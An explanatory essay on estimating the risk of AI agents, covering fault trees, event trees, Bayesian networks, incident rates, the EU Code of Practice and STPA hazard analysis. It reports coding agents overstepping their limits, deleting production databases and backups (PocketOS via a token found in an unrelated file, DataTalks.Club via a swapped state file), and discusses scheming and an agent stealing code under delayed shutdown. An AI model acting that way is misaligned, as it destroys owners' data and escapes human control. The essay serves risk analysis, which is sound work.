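# Estimating the risk of AI agents from failure paths and from incident rates

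## Two ways to estimate the risk from an AI agent

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands, with limited human supervision. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone has checked them. Firms, regulators and insurers want to know how often an agent will cause harm and how bad the harm will be. One way to estimate this is to list the steps that could lead to harm, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities. Another is to count agents' failures, in tests or in service, and divide by the amount of use. Either estimate describes a particular agent in a particular setting, and much of the difficulty is in judging whether it still holds in a different setting.

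### Terms

Definitions of an AI agent vary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed them in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a partly autonomous system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue particular goals, using tools when needed. The OECD uses "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several agents divide up a task and work for long periods with little supervision.

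*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent if it meets four conditions. It must (1) work with some autonomy, (2) pursue a complex goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls unaided, (3) have write access to a computer and choose its own tools, and (4) adapt to new tasks. Write access matters most for risk because it lets an agent do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output. The index leaves out products that can only write code. A study of risk should include a coding agent with access to a company's servers, so the OECD's wider definition suits the subject better.

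A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage itself. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. They take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many product safety standards. Severity may be an amount of money, hours of outage, lost records or injuries. A risk estimate needs both probability and severity, because an agent that misfiles a document every day and an agent that wipes a ledger once in ten years could cost their owner the same on average, yet the owner would want different precautions against them. Touzet and colleagues treat a high score on a test of dangerous capability as an input to a risk estimate, not as a risk in itself, because the damage also depends on who uses the capability, against what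 target, and by what route.

An incident is an event in real use that caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused it and did not. A list of incidents, however long, gives no probability. That takes a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which someone counts the failures: tasks, conversations, miles or policy-years. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, make the point from epidemiology, where a count of cases means little without a defined population at risk. They followed 200 agents through the same 18 tasks in a closed test environment and recorded how often an agent strayed beyond its assignment, for instance by searching the system outside its task folder. It happened in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%. It also happened at least once with 72 of the 200 agents, or 36%. Both figures are correct, and a reader who mistook one unit for the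 other would be out by a factor of two. Jiang and Colditz measured use in tasks because a fast model gets through more work in an hour than a slow one. (They also use "exposure" as epidemiologists do, for a suspected cause such as smoking. That is a different sense of the word from the amount of use.)

### A coding agent and a production database

Imagine a firm whose coding agent can write to the production database, the live database that holds its customers' records. The agent does 120,000 tasks a year. Of these, 90% are routine feature work, such as adding a button, changing a form, or fixing a bug. The other 10% are database maintenance, which normally involves commands that delete or restructure data. The firm is worried about permanent data loss and has two safeguards against it. An approval gate holds each destructive command until a person confirms it, and backups let the firm restore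 what a command has destroyed.

Here the hazard is the agent's write access. A mistaken deletion is a near miss if the reviewer rejects it. If it runs and the firm repairs the damage from a backup after a morning's outage, it is an incident of moderate severity. If it runs and there is no usable backup, it is the disaster. The number of maintenance tasks may be a better measure of exposure than all 120,000 tasks, since feature work gives the agent few occasions to delete anything.

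The firm is invented, but something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. In The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, Jer Crane, the maker of PocketOS, says the agent met a mismatch in credentials and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token that nobody at PocketOS had realised was so powerful. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that, according to Crane, Railway's interface required no confirmation and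 the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume deleted both.

The OECD entry for the event lists significant data loss, while The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data and cautions that some of the story rests on the chatbot's own account. A count of permanent losses based only on the OECD entry would therefore be one too high. A single deletion also isn't enough to calculate a rate without the number of similar tasks that agents completed safely.

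### Tracing paths and counting failures

In a failure-path model of the imaginary firm, three things must go wrong: the agent wrongly issues a destructive command, the reviewer approves it, and the backups fail to restore the data. An analyst estimates how likely each step is, given the steps before it, and combines the estimates. Touzet and colleagues divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and severities to them. They argue that neither is much use alone, because an analyst with only figures has an incomplete picture of the risk, and one with only scenarios cannot settle a trade-off.

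To make an aggregate estimate, the analyst counts the losses over some body of use and divides by the exposure, without analyzing the steps that led to the losses. The estimate may be quite accurate, but it doesn't explain why they happened.

A failure-path model lets a firm estimate how a change would affect its risk before anything has gone wrong. If the firm moves its backups to a separate provider, the analyst can alter that step, check whether the others still hold, and work out the new risk. But the model covers only the paths that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes this as a serious obstacle. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify in advance how a component may fail, but there is no such complete list for a general-purpose AI system working in an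 open-ended environment. An analyst could easily have missed an over-powerful token that its owners did not know about.

Counting incidents has roughly the opposite strengths. A complete count includes every route to failure that has occurred, even those nobody foresaw. But it averages over the mix of work and safeguards that produced it, gives little guidance on events too rare to have happened yet, and does not show whether the firm should spend money on the gate or the backups.

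The two approaches overlap in practice. For example, a count of past approvals is a sensible basis for estimating the chance that a reviewer approves a bad command, which is one step in a failure path. Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments (benchmarks and other tests), historical incident data and expert judgement, and find fault with all three. Benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how often it will matter. Incidents are reported selectively, and the reports often omit what the AI contributed. Experts struggle to give informed figures without data to calibrate on. Either approach can use any of this evidence, but the failure-path approach applies it to individual steps in a causal chain, while the incident-rate approach applies it to the outcome as a whole.

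It is best to avoid calling the approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up", because the labels have no stable meaning. Counting could be called top-down in the sense that it starts from a total, and failure-path modelling bottom-up in the sense that it builds from parts. But a fault tree, a standard diagram for tracing causes, starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down. Touzet and colleagues list the fault tree as top-down and the event tree, which runs forward from a starting event, as bottom-up, although both are causal methods.

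A safety argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also starts from a total and divides it, but its method is still causal. For a coding agent at a firm named RobotCorp, it sets a ceiling of 1 in 20,000 on the probability of harm that involves no human malice. It allots half of that, 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and the other half to scheming, meaning an agent's covert pursuit of aims that its operators do not share. It then divides scheming into harm that reaches people through product code and harm from the agent's actions on RobotCorp's own systems. These figures are ceilings that the argument has to justify, not measured rates.

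### What an estimate is for

How good an estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. To decide whether to release an agent, a developer needs to know whether the risk is below some limit, so a cautious upper bound may be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes risk assessment as a process in which developers compare results with thresholds, and crossing a threshold calls for a specific response, such as further mitigation.

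To choose between a second reviewer and a second backup, the imaginary firm only needs to know which would prevent more loss. An error that inflates both estimates equally would not change the ranking, but it would make an insurance premium too high. An insurer needs to know the absolute level of loss because its premiums have to cover the average loss across many customers, plus a reserve for the rare customer who loses everything.

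### When the deployment changes

Transfer means using an estimate made for one deployment to predict the risk in another. Almost every practical use of an estimate involves some of it, since the tests come before the release and the insurer's past customers are not the new one. Deployments of what is nominally the same agent can differ in at least these ways:

- The mix of tasks. A customer who uses the agent mainly for database maintenance gives it far more chances to delete something than the imaginary firm does. Engineers call these proportions an operational profile.
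- Tools and permissions. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a table at all, and one that finds a stray token may be able to delete much more than its owner intended.
- Safeguards. An approval gate is worth less when the reviewer has 200 requests to clear before lunch, and a backup is worth less when it shares a volume with the original.
- The model version. A vendor's update can change how the agent interprets an instruction while everything on the customer's side stays the same.
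- Attackers. An internal tool may meet none. An agent that reads incoming email may meet instructions planted by someone who wants the data gone.
- The number of agents. Several agents at work on one database can undo each other's changes, or all make the same mistake in the same minute.

Some of these change the chance of failure on a given task. Others change only the yearly total, because the agent does more tasks or riskier ones. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a figure from a careless firm will overstate the danger at a careful one.

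Researchers who run the tests acknowledge the problem. Casper and Mindermann note that an evaluation's result may depend substantially on how the evaluators configured the system and set up the test, and they report consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what agents do reliably on real tasks. Jiang and Colditz say their figures show what their method can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. Some variation would remain even if nothing on the list changed. In a second study, on data analysis, Jiang and Colditz compared pairs of agents that ran on the same model and worked on the same task. In 19% of pairs, one agent was right and the other wrong.

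### What the European Code of Practice requires

Risk estimates are now a regulatory matter for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice designed to help developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is optional and that developers can show compliance by other means. The Commission planned to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The chapter concerns "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. One firm's lost database would normally fall outside it, but estimating either kind of risk poses the same problem of method.

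Signatories must do both risk modelling, which the chapter defines as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and risk estimation, which covers the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Both tasks call for methods that are at least "state of the art". The European Commission defines that phrase only generally, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and names no qualifying method. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on what the state of the art is, so a developer has little guidance for choosing between methods.

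The chapter also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which exempts the developer from some duties, including external evaluation. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability benchmarks, and there must be no reasonable grounds, such as a known difference between the models, to expect materially greater risk. The benchmark condition compares the models and not how customers use them, so a change in use would count only if the developer foresaw that it opened a new path to harm or if it gave some other reason for concern.

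## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Analysts usually represent a failure-path model as a fault tree, an event tree or a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others. Fault trees and event trees come from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was their first large-scale use. Many analyses combine the two, using an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for each safeguard that might fail.

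### How to build a fault tree

The unwanted event at the head of a fault tree is called the top event. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft manual for oil and gas drilling, warn that "System A fails" is usually too vague a top event, because a system can fail in several ways and perhaps only one of them leads to the harm under study. For the imaginary firm with the coding agent, "data loss" would also be too vague, since it could mean a morning's outage or the permanent destruction of records. A better top event is "a mistake by the agent permanently destroys customer records".

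The analyst then asks what would have to happen for the top event to occur, and joins the answers with logic gates (unrelated to the firm's approval gate). An AND gate means that every event joined by it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The analyst repeats the question for each answer until only basic events remain, which need no further breakdown. Cross and Youngblood advise stopping at the level where failure data exist, because nobody can quantify a more detailed tree.

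The firm's fault tree has permanent loss at the top, connected by an AND gate to three basic events: the wrong command, the mistaken approval and the failed backup.

Suppose three basic events have probabilities p, q and r. If they are independent, so that one happening does not change the probability of the others, the probability of the event above them is:

Under an AND gate: p × q × r

Under an OR gate: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × (1 − r)

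The second formula is 1 minus the chance that none of the events happens. Adding the three probabilities instead would count some cases twice, though the error is slight when all three are small.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were missing. The firm's tree has only one, which contains all three events. Larger trees have many, and Touzet and colleagues suggest using these cut sets to decide which paths to quantify and guard first.

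Cut sets can also show that a single event would defeat both a safeguard and its backup. Cross and Youngblood analyze part of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. One of its seals closes under hydraulic pressure from either of two control pods, blue and yellow. The tree for this seal has eight minimal cut sets. Three are pairs of events, such as the yellow pod failing and the driller forgetting to switch to the blue one. The other five are single events, including a failure of both pods from the same cause. The analyst enters that event twice, once under each pod. The pods are beneath an AND gate, and the event satisfies both sides of it, so the second pod gives no protection against this failure.

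### The database case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agent wrongly issues a destructive command on 0.0005 of its tasks, or one in 2,000. The reviewer misses 0.1 of those commands, and the backup fails 0.05 of the time. If the three events are independent, the probability of permanent loss on any one task is

0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000025

or 2.5 in a million. Over 120,000 tasks a year, that makes 0.3 expected losses, roughly one every three years.

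An event tree begins with a starting event, such as an agent running the wrong command, and follows what could happen next. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* (2019), a chapter of guidance on dam and levee safety, sets out the rules. The branches leaving any point must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. The analyst multiplies probabilities along a path and adds them across paths that end in the same kind of outcome. The starting event normally has a frequency, such as floods per year, and the later branches have probabilities.

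At the imaginary firm, the agent issues 60 wrong destructive commands a year. The reviewer catches 54 of them, which are near misses. The other six run. On average, the firm restores its data from the backup after 5.7 of those and suffers only an outage, while the remaining 0.3 cause permanent loss. The fault tree gave the same 0.3, but the event tree also shows the milder outcomes, so the analyst can assign a cost to each outcome and calculate the total expected cost.

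Each branch probability is conditional on all the earlier events on the path having happened. The Bureau of Reclamation warns that analysts find this hard to keep in mind, especially when the earlier events are very unlikely. It also warns against splitting a step so finely that the estimated risk depends on the number of branches. If an analyst divided the reviewer's mistake into three smaller mistakes and gave each a probability of 0.2, the product would be 0.008 instead of 0.1. The estimated risk would fall by more than 90% although nothing at the firm had changed.

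### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The firm probably got its figure of 0.05 from routine restore tests, in which nobody was attacking the backup. The calculation needs something else: the probability that the backup fails when an agent has just run a destructive command. Suppose that in 20% of those cases the agent's credentials also let it destroy the backup, and it does so. The backup then fails in all of that 20%, and in 5% of the other 80%:

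0.2 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24

The reviewer still misses six commands a year, so expected losses rise to 6 × 0.24, or 1.44 a year. That is almost five times the first estimate, even though the agent makes no more mistakes and the reviewer is as careful as before. In the fault tree, "backup fails" changes from a basic event to an OR gate above two causes, an ordinary fault and over-broad credentials.

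This is a common-cause failure, since the same credentials expose both the live database and the copy meant to replace it. Cross and Youngblood regard such dependence as a main reason for building detailed trees. If safeguards were known to be independent, an analyst could just multiply their failure rates. Dependence can also lower the risk. A rig crew would not normally take two standby generators out of service for maintenance at once, so a cut set made up of those two events is spurious and the analyst should delete it.

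Sometimes an analyst knows how often each safeguard fails but not how often they fail together. With the original figures of 0.1 and 0.05, the firm's expected losses could then be anywhere from zero to three a year. They would reach three if every backup failure followed a command that the reviewer had wrongly approved. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also avoids assuming independence when it computes a bound on the risk of an agent's actions, because methods that assume it can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains several tools together. The drawback is that the agent may become less useful.

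### Two databases that agents deleted

In February 2026 a coding agent destroyed the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, along with its automated backups. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev, details his own part in the incident. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and records what it manages in a state file. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform treated the platform as if it did not exist and started to build duplicates.

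Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates and fetched the old file from his previous computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current file with it, which Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed destroying the duplicates with a single Terraform command, as a cleaner method than deleting them one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But the old file listed the real platform, and the command removed the database, the servers, the network and the automated snapshots. Amazon found a snapshot he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. This is accurate but incomplete, because by Grigorev's account the real platform was at risk only once the agent had swapped the files.

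The case shows dependence in two places. The snapshots disappeared with the database, much as in the invented example. The human check was not independent of the agent's mistake either, because Grigorev also believed the command would remove only duplicates. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong commands on average may catch very few of those based on a belief the reviewer shares.

The deletion at PocketOS two months later, in which an agent used an over-powerful token to wipe a storage volume, followed a different path. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment and found the token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a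 volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

Crane writes that customers could not limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the set-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

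More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed the newest usable backup was three months old, and PocketOS had resumed work using it. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data.

If Crane or Grigorev had drawn a fault tree beforehand, it might well have left out both the path the agent took, making the risk estimate too low, and the provider's hidden copy, making it too high. Both incidents became known because Crane and Grigorev wrote about them, so neither can be used to estimate a rate.

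### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a node for each event or condition, and arrows from each node to those that depend on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the database case, an arrow runs from "credentials reach the backup" to "backup fails". The second node's table shows that the backup fails with probability 1 if the credentials reach it and 0.05 if they do not. If the credentials have a 20% chance of reaching the backup, the overall probability that it fails is 0.24, as before.

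An analyst can also use a network to reason from effects back to causes. Suppose the firm loses its data and does not yet know why. Before the loss, the chance that the agent held over-broad credentials was 20%. Out of every 24 backup failures, 20 involve such credentials, so the chance is now about 83%, and the firm can check the credentials first.

The firm can also use new data to revise the probabilities in the tables. Suppose its 20% was a guess, which it weighted as if it had found over-broad credentials in two of ten sessions. It then inspects 40 of the agent's sessions and finds them in two. The combined record is 4 out of 50, or 8%. The backup's failure probability falls from 0.24 to 0.126, and expected losses fall from 1.44 to about 0.76 a year. If the firm had been surer of its first guess, the same inspection would have changed the estimate less. The firm could use restore tests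 to update the other row of the table. Grigorev now runs one every night, using an automated job that builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it answers a query.

The PocketOS case suggests a second arrow. There, one token gave the agent access to the backups and also a route on which nobody had to confirm anything. If the imaginary firm's over-broad credentials did both, every wrong command issued with them would end in permanent loss. With 60 wrong commands a year, the expected losses would be:

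60 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 12.24

That is about 40 times the first estimate, and 12 of those losses come from the credentials alone.

Bayesian networks have practical limits. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten others of the same kind needs a table with 1,024 rows, which an analyst has to fill in. A more fundamental limit is that the arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback, as Jackson and colleagues point out. At the firm, for example, a reviewer who hurries through requests might clear them quickly, so managers would send more, leaving even less time for each. An analyst can represent this loop by giving each month its own nodes, so that this month's workload affects this month's errors, which affect next month's workload. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of extension feasible, but it adds many more numbers to estimate in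 a field where data are already scarce.

### Comparing safeguards

The table shows how different changes would affect the imaginary firm's expected permanent losses a year, under three assumptions about the agent's credentials.

| Change | Credentials play no part | Credentials reach the backup in 20% of cases | Credentials also bypass the reviewer in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.44 | 12.24 |
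| Halve the reviewer's misses | 0.15 | 0.72 | 12.12 |
| Halve ordinary backup faults | 0.15 | 1.32 | 12.12 |
| Remove over-broad credentials | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first column, improving the reviewer and improving the backup reduce the risk equally. In the second, improving the reviewer helps much more, because most backup failures no longer come from ordinary faults. In the third, neither helps much, and the firm should deal with the credentials first. An analyst who leaves out the shared cause therefore gets both the total and the order of priorities wrong.

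*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a scoring system for agents and robots. The system measures a set of controls by how many times less likely it makes a catastrophe on a given path. At the imaginary firm, the reviewer alone would cut losses tenfold and the original backup alone twentyfold. When the credentials reach the backup in 20% of cases, the pair cuts losses by a factor of about 42, rather than the 200 found by multiplying the separate factors. Karim and colleagues likewise say that analysts must model overlapping controls jointly to avoid counting their benefits twice.

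Karim and colleagues' method produces a relative risk score rather than an estimate of loss. In a simulation of a warehouse robot, the remaining risk was about 2.56 million, with no unit, and they say such scores are only for comparison.

### Why general-purpose agents strain the method

A calculation like the firm's assumes that the analyst knows the paths to harm, can define each event well enough to give it a probability, and has modelled how the events depend on one another. All three are harder with a general-purpose agent than with a pump.

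The list of paths is hard to complete partly because an agent, unlike water blocked by a valve, can look for new ones. When the agent at PocketOS met a credential problem, it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the combination of unpredictable language models with autonomous decisions whose effects compound. People are also poor at noticing gaps, and in experiments those shown a fault tree with missing branches tend to underestimate how much has been left out.

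Defining the events is no easier. At DataTalks.Club, a decisive step was unpacking an archive, and an approval gate that held only destructive commands would have let that step through. The probability of a wrong command also depends on the task. The imaginary firm's 0.0005 is an average over all tasks. If every such mistake occurred during database maintenance, which makes up a tenth of the work, the rate would be 0.005 on those tasks and zero on the rest. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a presentation on self-driving vehicles, argues that single failure probabilities suit hardware but not software or machine learning. It proposes recording how failure rates vary across simulated and real conditions, then sampling from that range to get a spread of results for the top event. This is an improvement, but it still misses any trigger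 that nobody has thought of, as the presentation acknowledges.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others. Modelling these dependencies takes work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs, and the extra estimates may be too uncertain to improve the model. Adding a second agent to check the first one's commands doesn't make their failures independent if both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

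Defenders of the method reply that a tree can be useful without being complete. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues consulted thought that many current models give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. A lower bound may still help identify the weakest safeguard, though it cannot show that an agent is safe enough to release. Two models can also produce very different estimates of harm but the same result for which precaution would prevent the most, and Jackson and colleagues count that match as evidence in its own right.

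The reply is sound only when the missing paths run through the same safeguards as the paths in the tree. A firm that relied on the first column of the table would spend money on its reviewer or its backup, and if its credentials were like those at PocketOS, that spending would prevent about one loss in a hundred. As a precaution, the firm can add a plausible shared cause to the tree, even with a guessed probability, and see whether the order of priorities changes. The totals in the two columns that include the credentials differ more than eightfold, but removing the credentials prevents the most losses in both.

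## STPA, a hazard analysis without probabilities

An analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree only if somebody has thought of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for identifying such causes, based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed. It produces a list of ways a system could cause harm, without assigning them probabilities. Engineers use STPA in aviation, car-making, rail and defence, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to the AI agents that developers run inside their own companies.

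### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its final descent. Its software had to shut them down at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software's requirements did not mention it, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case from the handbook, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute one missile for another.

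Most older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, work out how each part could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. Those conditions hold well enough for much electromechanical equipment, but often not for systems that depend on software. In STAMP, Leveson's alternative, an accident happens when the people and programs controlling a process do not keep it within safe limits. Possible causes include a broken part, but also a missing requirement, a late warning and a mistaken belief.

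An analyst can include a missing requirement in a fault tree, but may never find it by asking how each part could fail, because in a case like the lander's every part does what its designers specified.

### The four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as the permanent destruction of customer records at the imaginary firm, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions, which is narrower than the usual sense of a source of harm. The agent's write access would not count, because the firm wants the agent to have it, just as an airline wants its aircraft in the air. Having no copy of the records that the firm could restore would count. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, which here is that the firm must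 always have such a copy. A firm can be in a hazardous state for months before a loss occurs, which gives it time to notice.

**Control structure.** Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. At the firm, managers set the agent's permissions, a reviewer approves or rejects its destructive commands, and the agent sends commands to the database. The diagram also shows feedback, which goes from the database to the agent and from the agent to the reviewer, who reads its summary of each request. Every controller has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. Alexey Grigorev's process model was wrong when he let a coding agent delete his database. He thought the agent was removing only duplicates.

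**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table shows these for the reviewer's approval, except in the last row, which uses a permission because only an action that continues over time can last too long.

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the firm |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take it when it is needed | The reviewer does not approve the second half of a restructuring, which leaves the records corrupted |
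| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The reviewer approves a deletion in the live database that the task did not call for |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The reviewer approves a deletion before the day's backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A manager leaves a temporary permission to delete in place after maintenance has ended |

**Loss scenarios.** Last, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. Google, which uses STPA on its own infrastructure, sorts the reasons into four groups. The controller may make a bad decision despite having good information, its information may be wrong or missing, a correct instruction may never reach the process, or the process may receive the instruction but not respond as it should.

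Suppose the agent's task is to clear old tables from a test database, and it connects to the live one by mistake. The reviewer sees a summary that says "delete 14 unused tables" and does not name the database. The reviewer checks that the task called for this and approves. The gate held the command as intended, and the reviewer followed the rules. In the firm's fault tree, this would be another case of "reviewer approves a wrong command", and managers might conclude that they need a more careful reviewer. But that reviewer would see the same summary. It would be better to show the name of the database, taken from the connection itself and not from the agent's description.

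Tests of the agent alone could show how often it connects to the wrong database, but they would not reveal the problem with the summary, which arises in the interaction between the agent and the person checking it.

### Applications to frontier AI

Researchers have published at least three analyses of this kind for advanced AI, all done on paper. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI company's internal research agent, which can read and write the company's code and use the web. The loss it considers is the agent stealing that code. Another team had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) for the same set-up. Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18, chose four unsafe control actions and worked out a loss scenario for each.

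Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: the company's software engineers, its safety and security staff, and the agent. They also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in the responsibilities described in developers' published safety plans, and another, FRAM, to look for harm that could build up from ordinary variation in how people and software do their work.

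In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) started from the simplest case, a human controller in charge of a process that contains an AI, rather than from a particular system. They compiled a table of AI-related reasons why control might fail, which analysts can use as prompts in the last step of an STPA. They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agents monitor chats for bomb threats.

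All three papers discuss delay. Carlucci and colleagues describe safety staff who correctly decide to shut an agent down but do so after the damage, because the company's procedure is slow or the warning sat in a queue. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect an attempted theft but put off the shutdown under pressure to finish important research. Barrett and colleagues point to the difference in speed between an AI and the people who oversee it. Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, but the harm also depends on how long the company takes to respond.

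Some of the findings concern responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents give an officer authority to widen an agent's deployment before a full audit, but name nobody who can narrow it and no owner for incident reporting. They note that such people may exist inside the companies. Mylius describes a system in which a software bug stops a command from clearing an agent's memory, and nothing confirms that the memory is empty.

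The findings about change over time matter most for transfer. Carlucci and colleagues note that when a developer upgrades its model, the monitoring may still be set up for the old one. An incident rate from before the upgrade would then describe a combination of agent and safeguard that no longer exists. Slower changes can also make a rate outdated, as exceptions to the rules accumulate and reviewers have more to read in the same number of hours. Since one set of policies governs the agent, the review and the monitoring, the safeguards can all weaken together, much as in a common-cause failure.

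Nobody has checked these findings against a developer's operating records. Mylius found causes that the earlier safety case had left out, but its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that STPA works better than other methods. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial at a developer. Barrett and colleagues found many rows of their table relevant to their intelligence agency case, but they had invented it and did not try another method on it. They also left out systems with several interacting agents.

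Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios, which they verified, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. They call the results candidates and say that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. This is a limitation for a method meant to find what people overlook, because two competent teams might overlook different things.

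### Faults found at Google

The evidence that STPA finds faults in working systems comes mostly from Google, and mostly from people who promote the method. Mylius cites a 2021 report by Falzone, of Google, and Thomas, co-author of the handbook, on a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas judged that finding the defects the engineers identified before they caused harm would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius does not say whether the engineers already knew about the incidents, which would have made the causes easier to find.

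Google has described an outage from 2021 in more detail. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that a reduction was pending. When the new quota took effect, the service failed. The program had followed its rules. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the calculation of quotas and much less into the figures that went into it, a pattern they say they often find. Their account doesn't make clear whether they analysed the program before or after the outage, so it is better evidence that STPA can explain an accident than that it can predict one.

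A case from Google Maps is more persuasive because engineers did the analysis before anyone had built the software. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned program for adding road closures to the map. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and send only the differences. If one closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison would show no difference, so the program would never resend it, and drivers would follow directions down a closed road. The engineers found this flaw in 26 hours of work and changed the design so that the program also checked the map itself. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that colleagues had already reviewed and approved the original design.

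So STPA did better here than an ordinary design review, but not necessarily better than a fault tree. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, but the trouble begins when a request does not get through, and an analyst working through possible failures might well have considered that.

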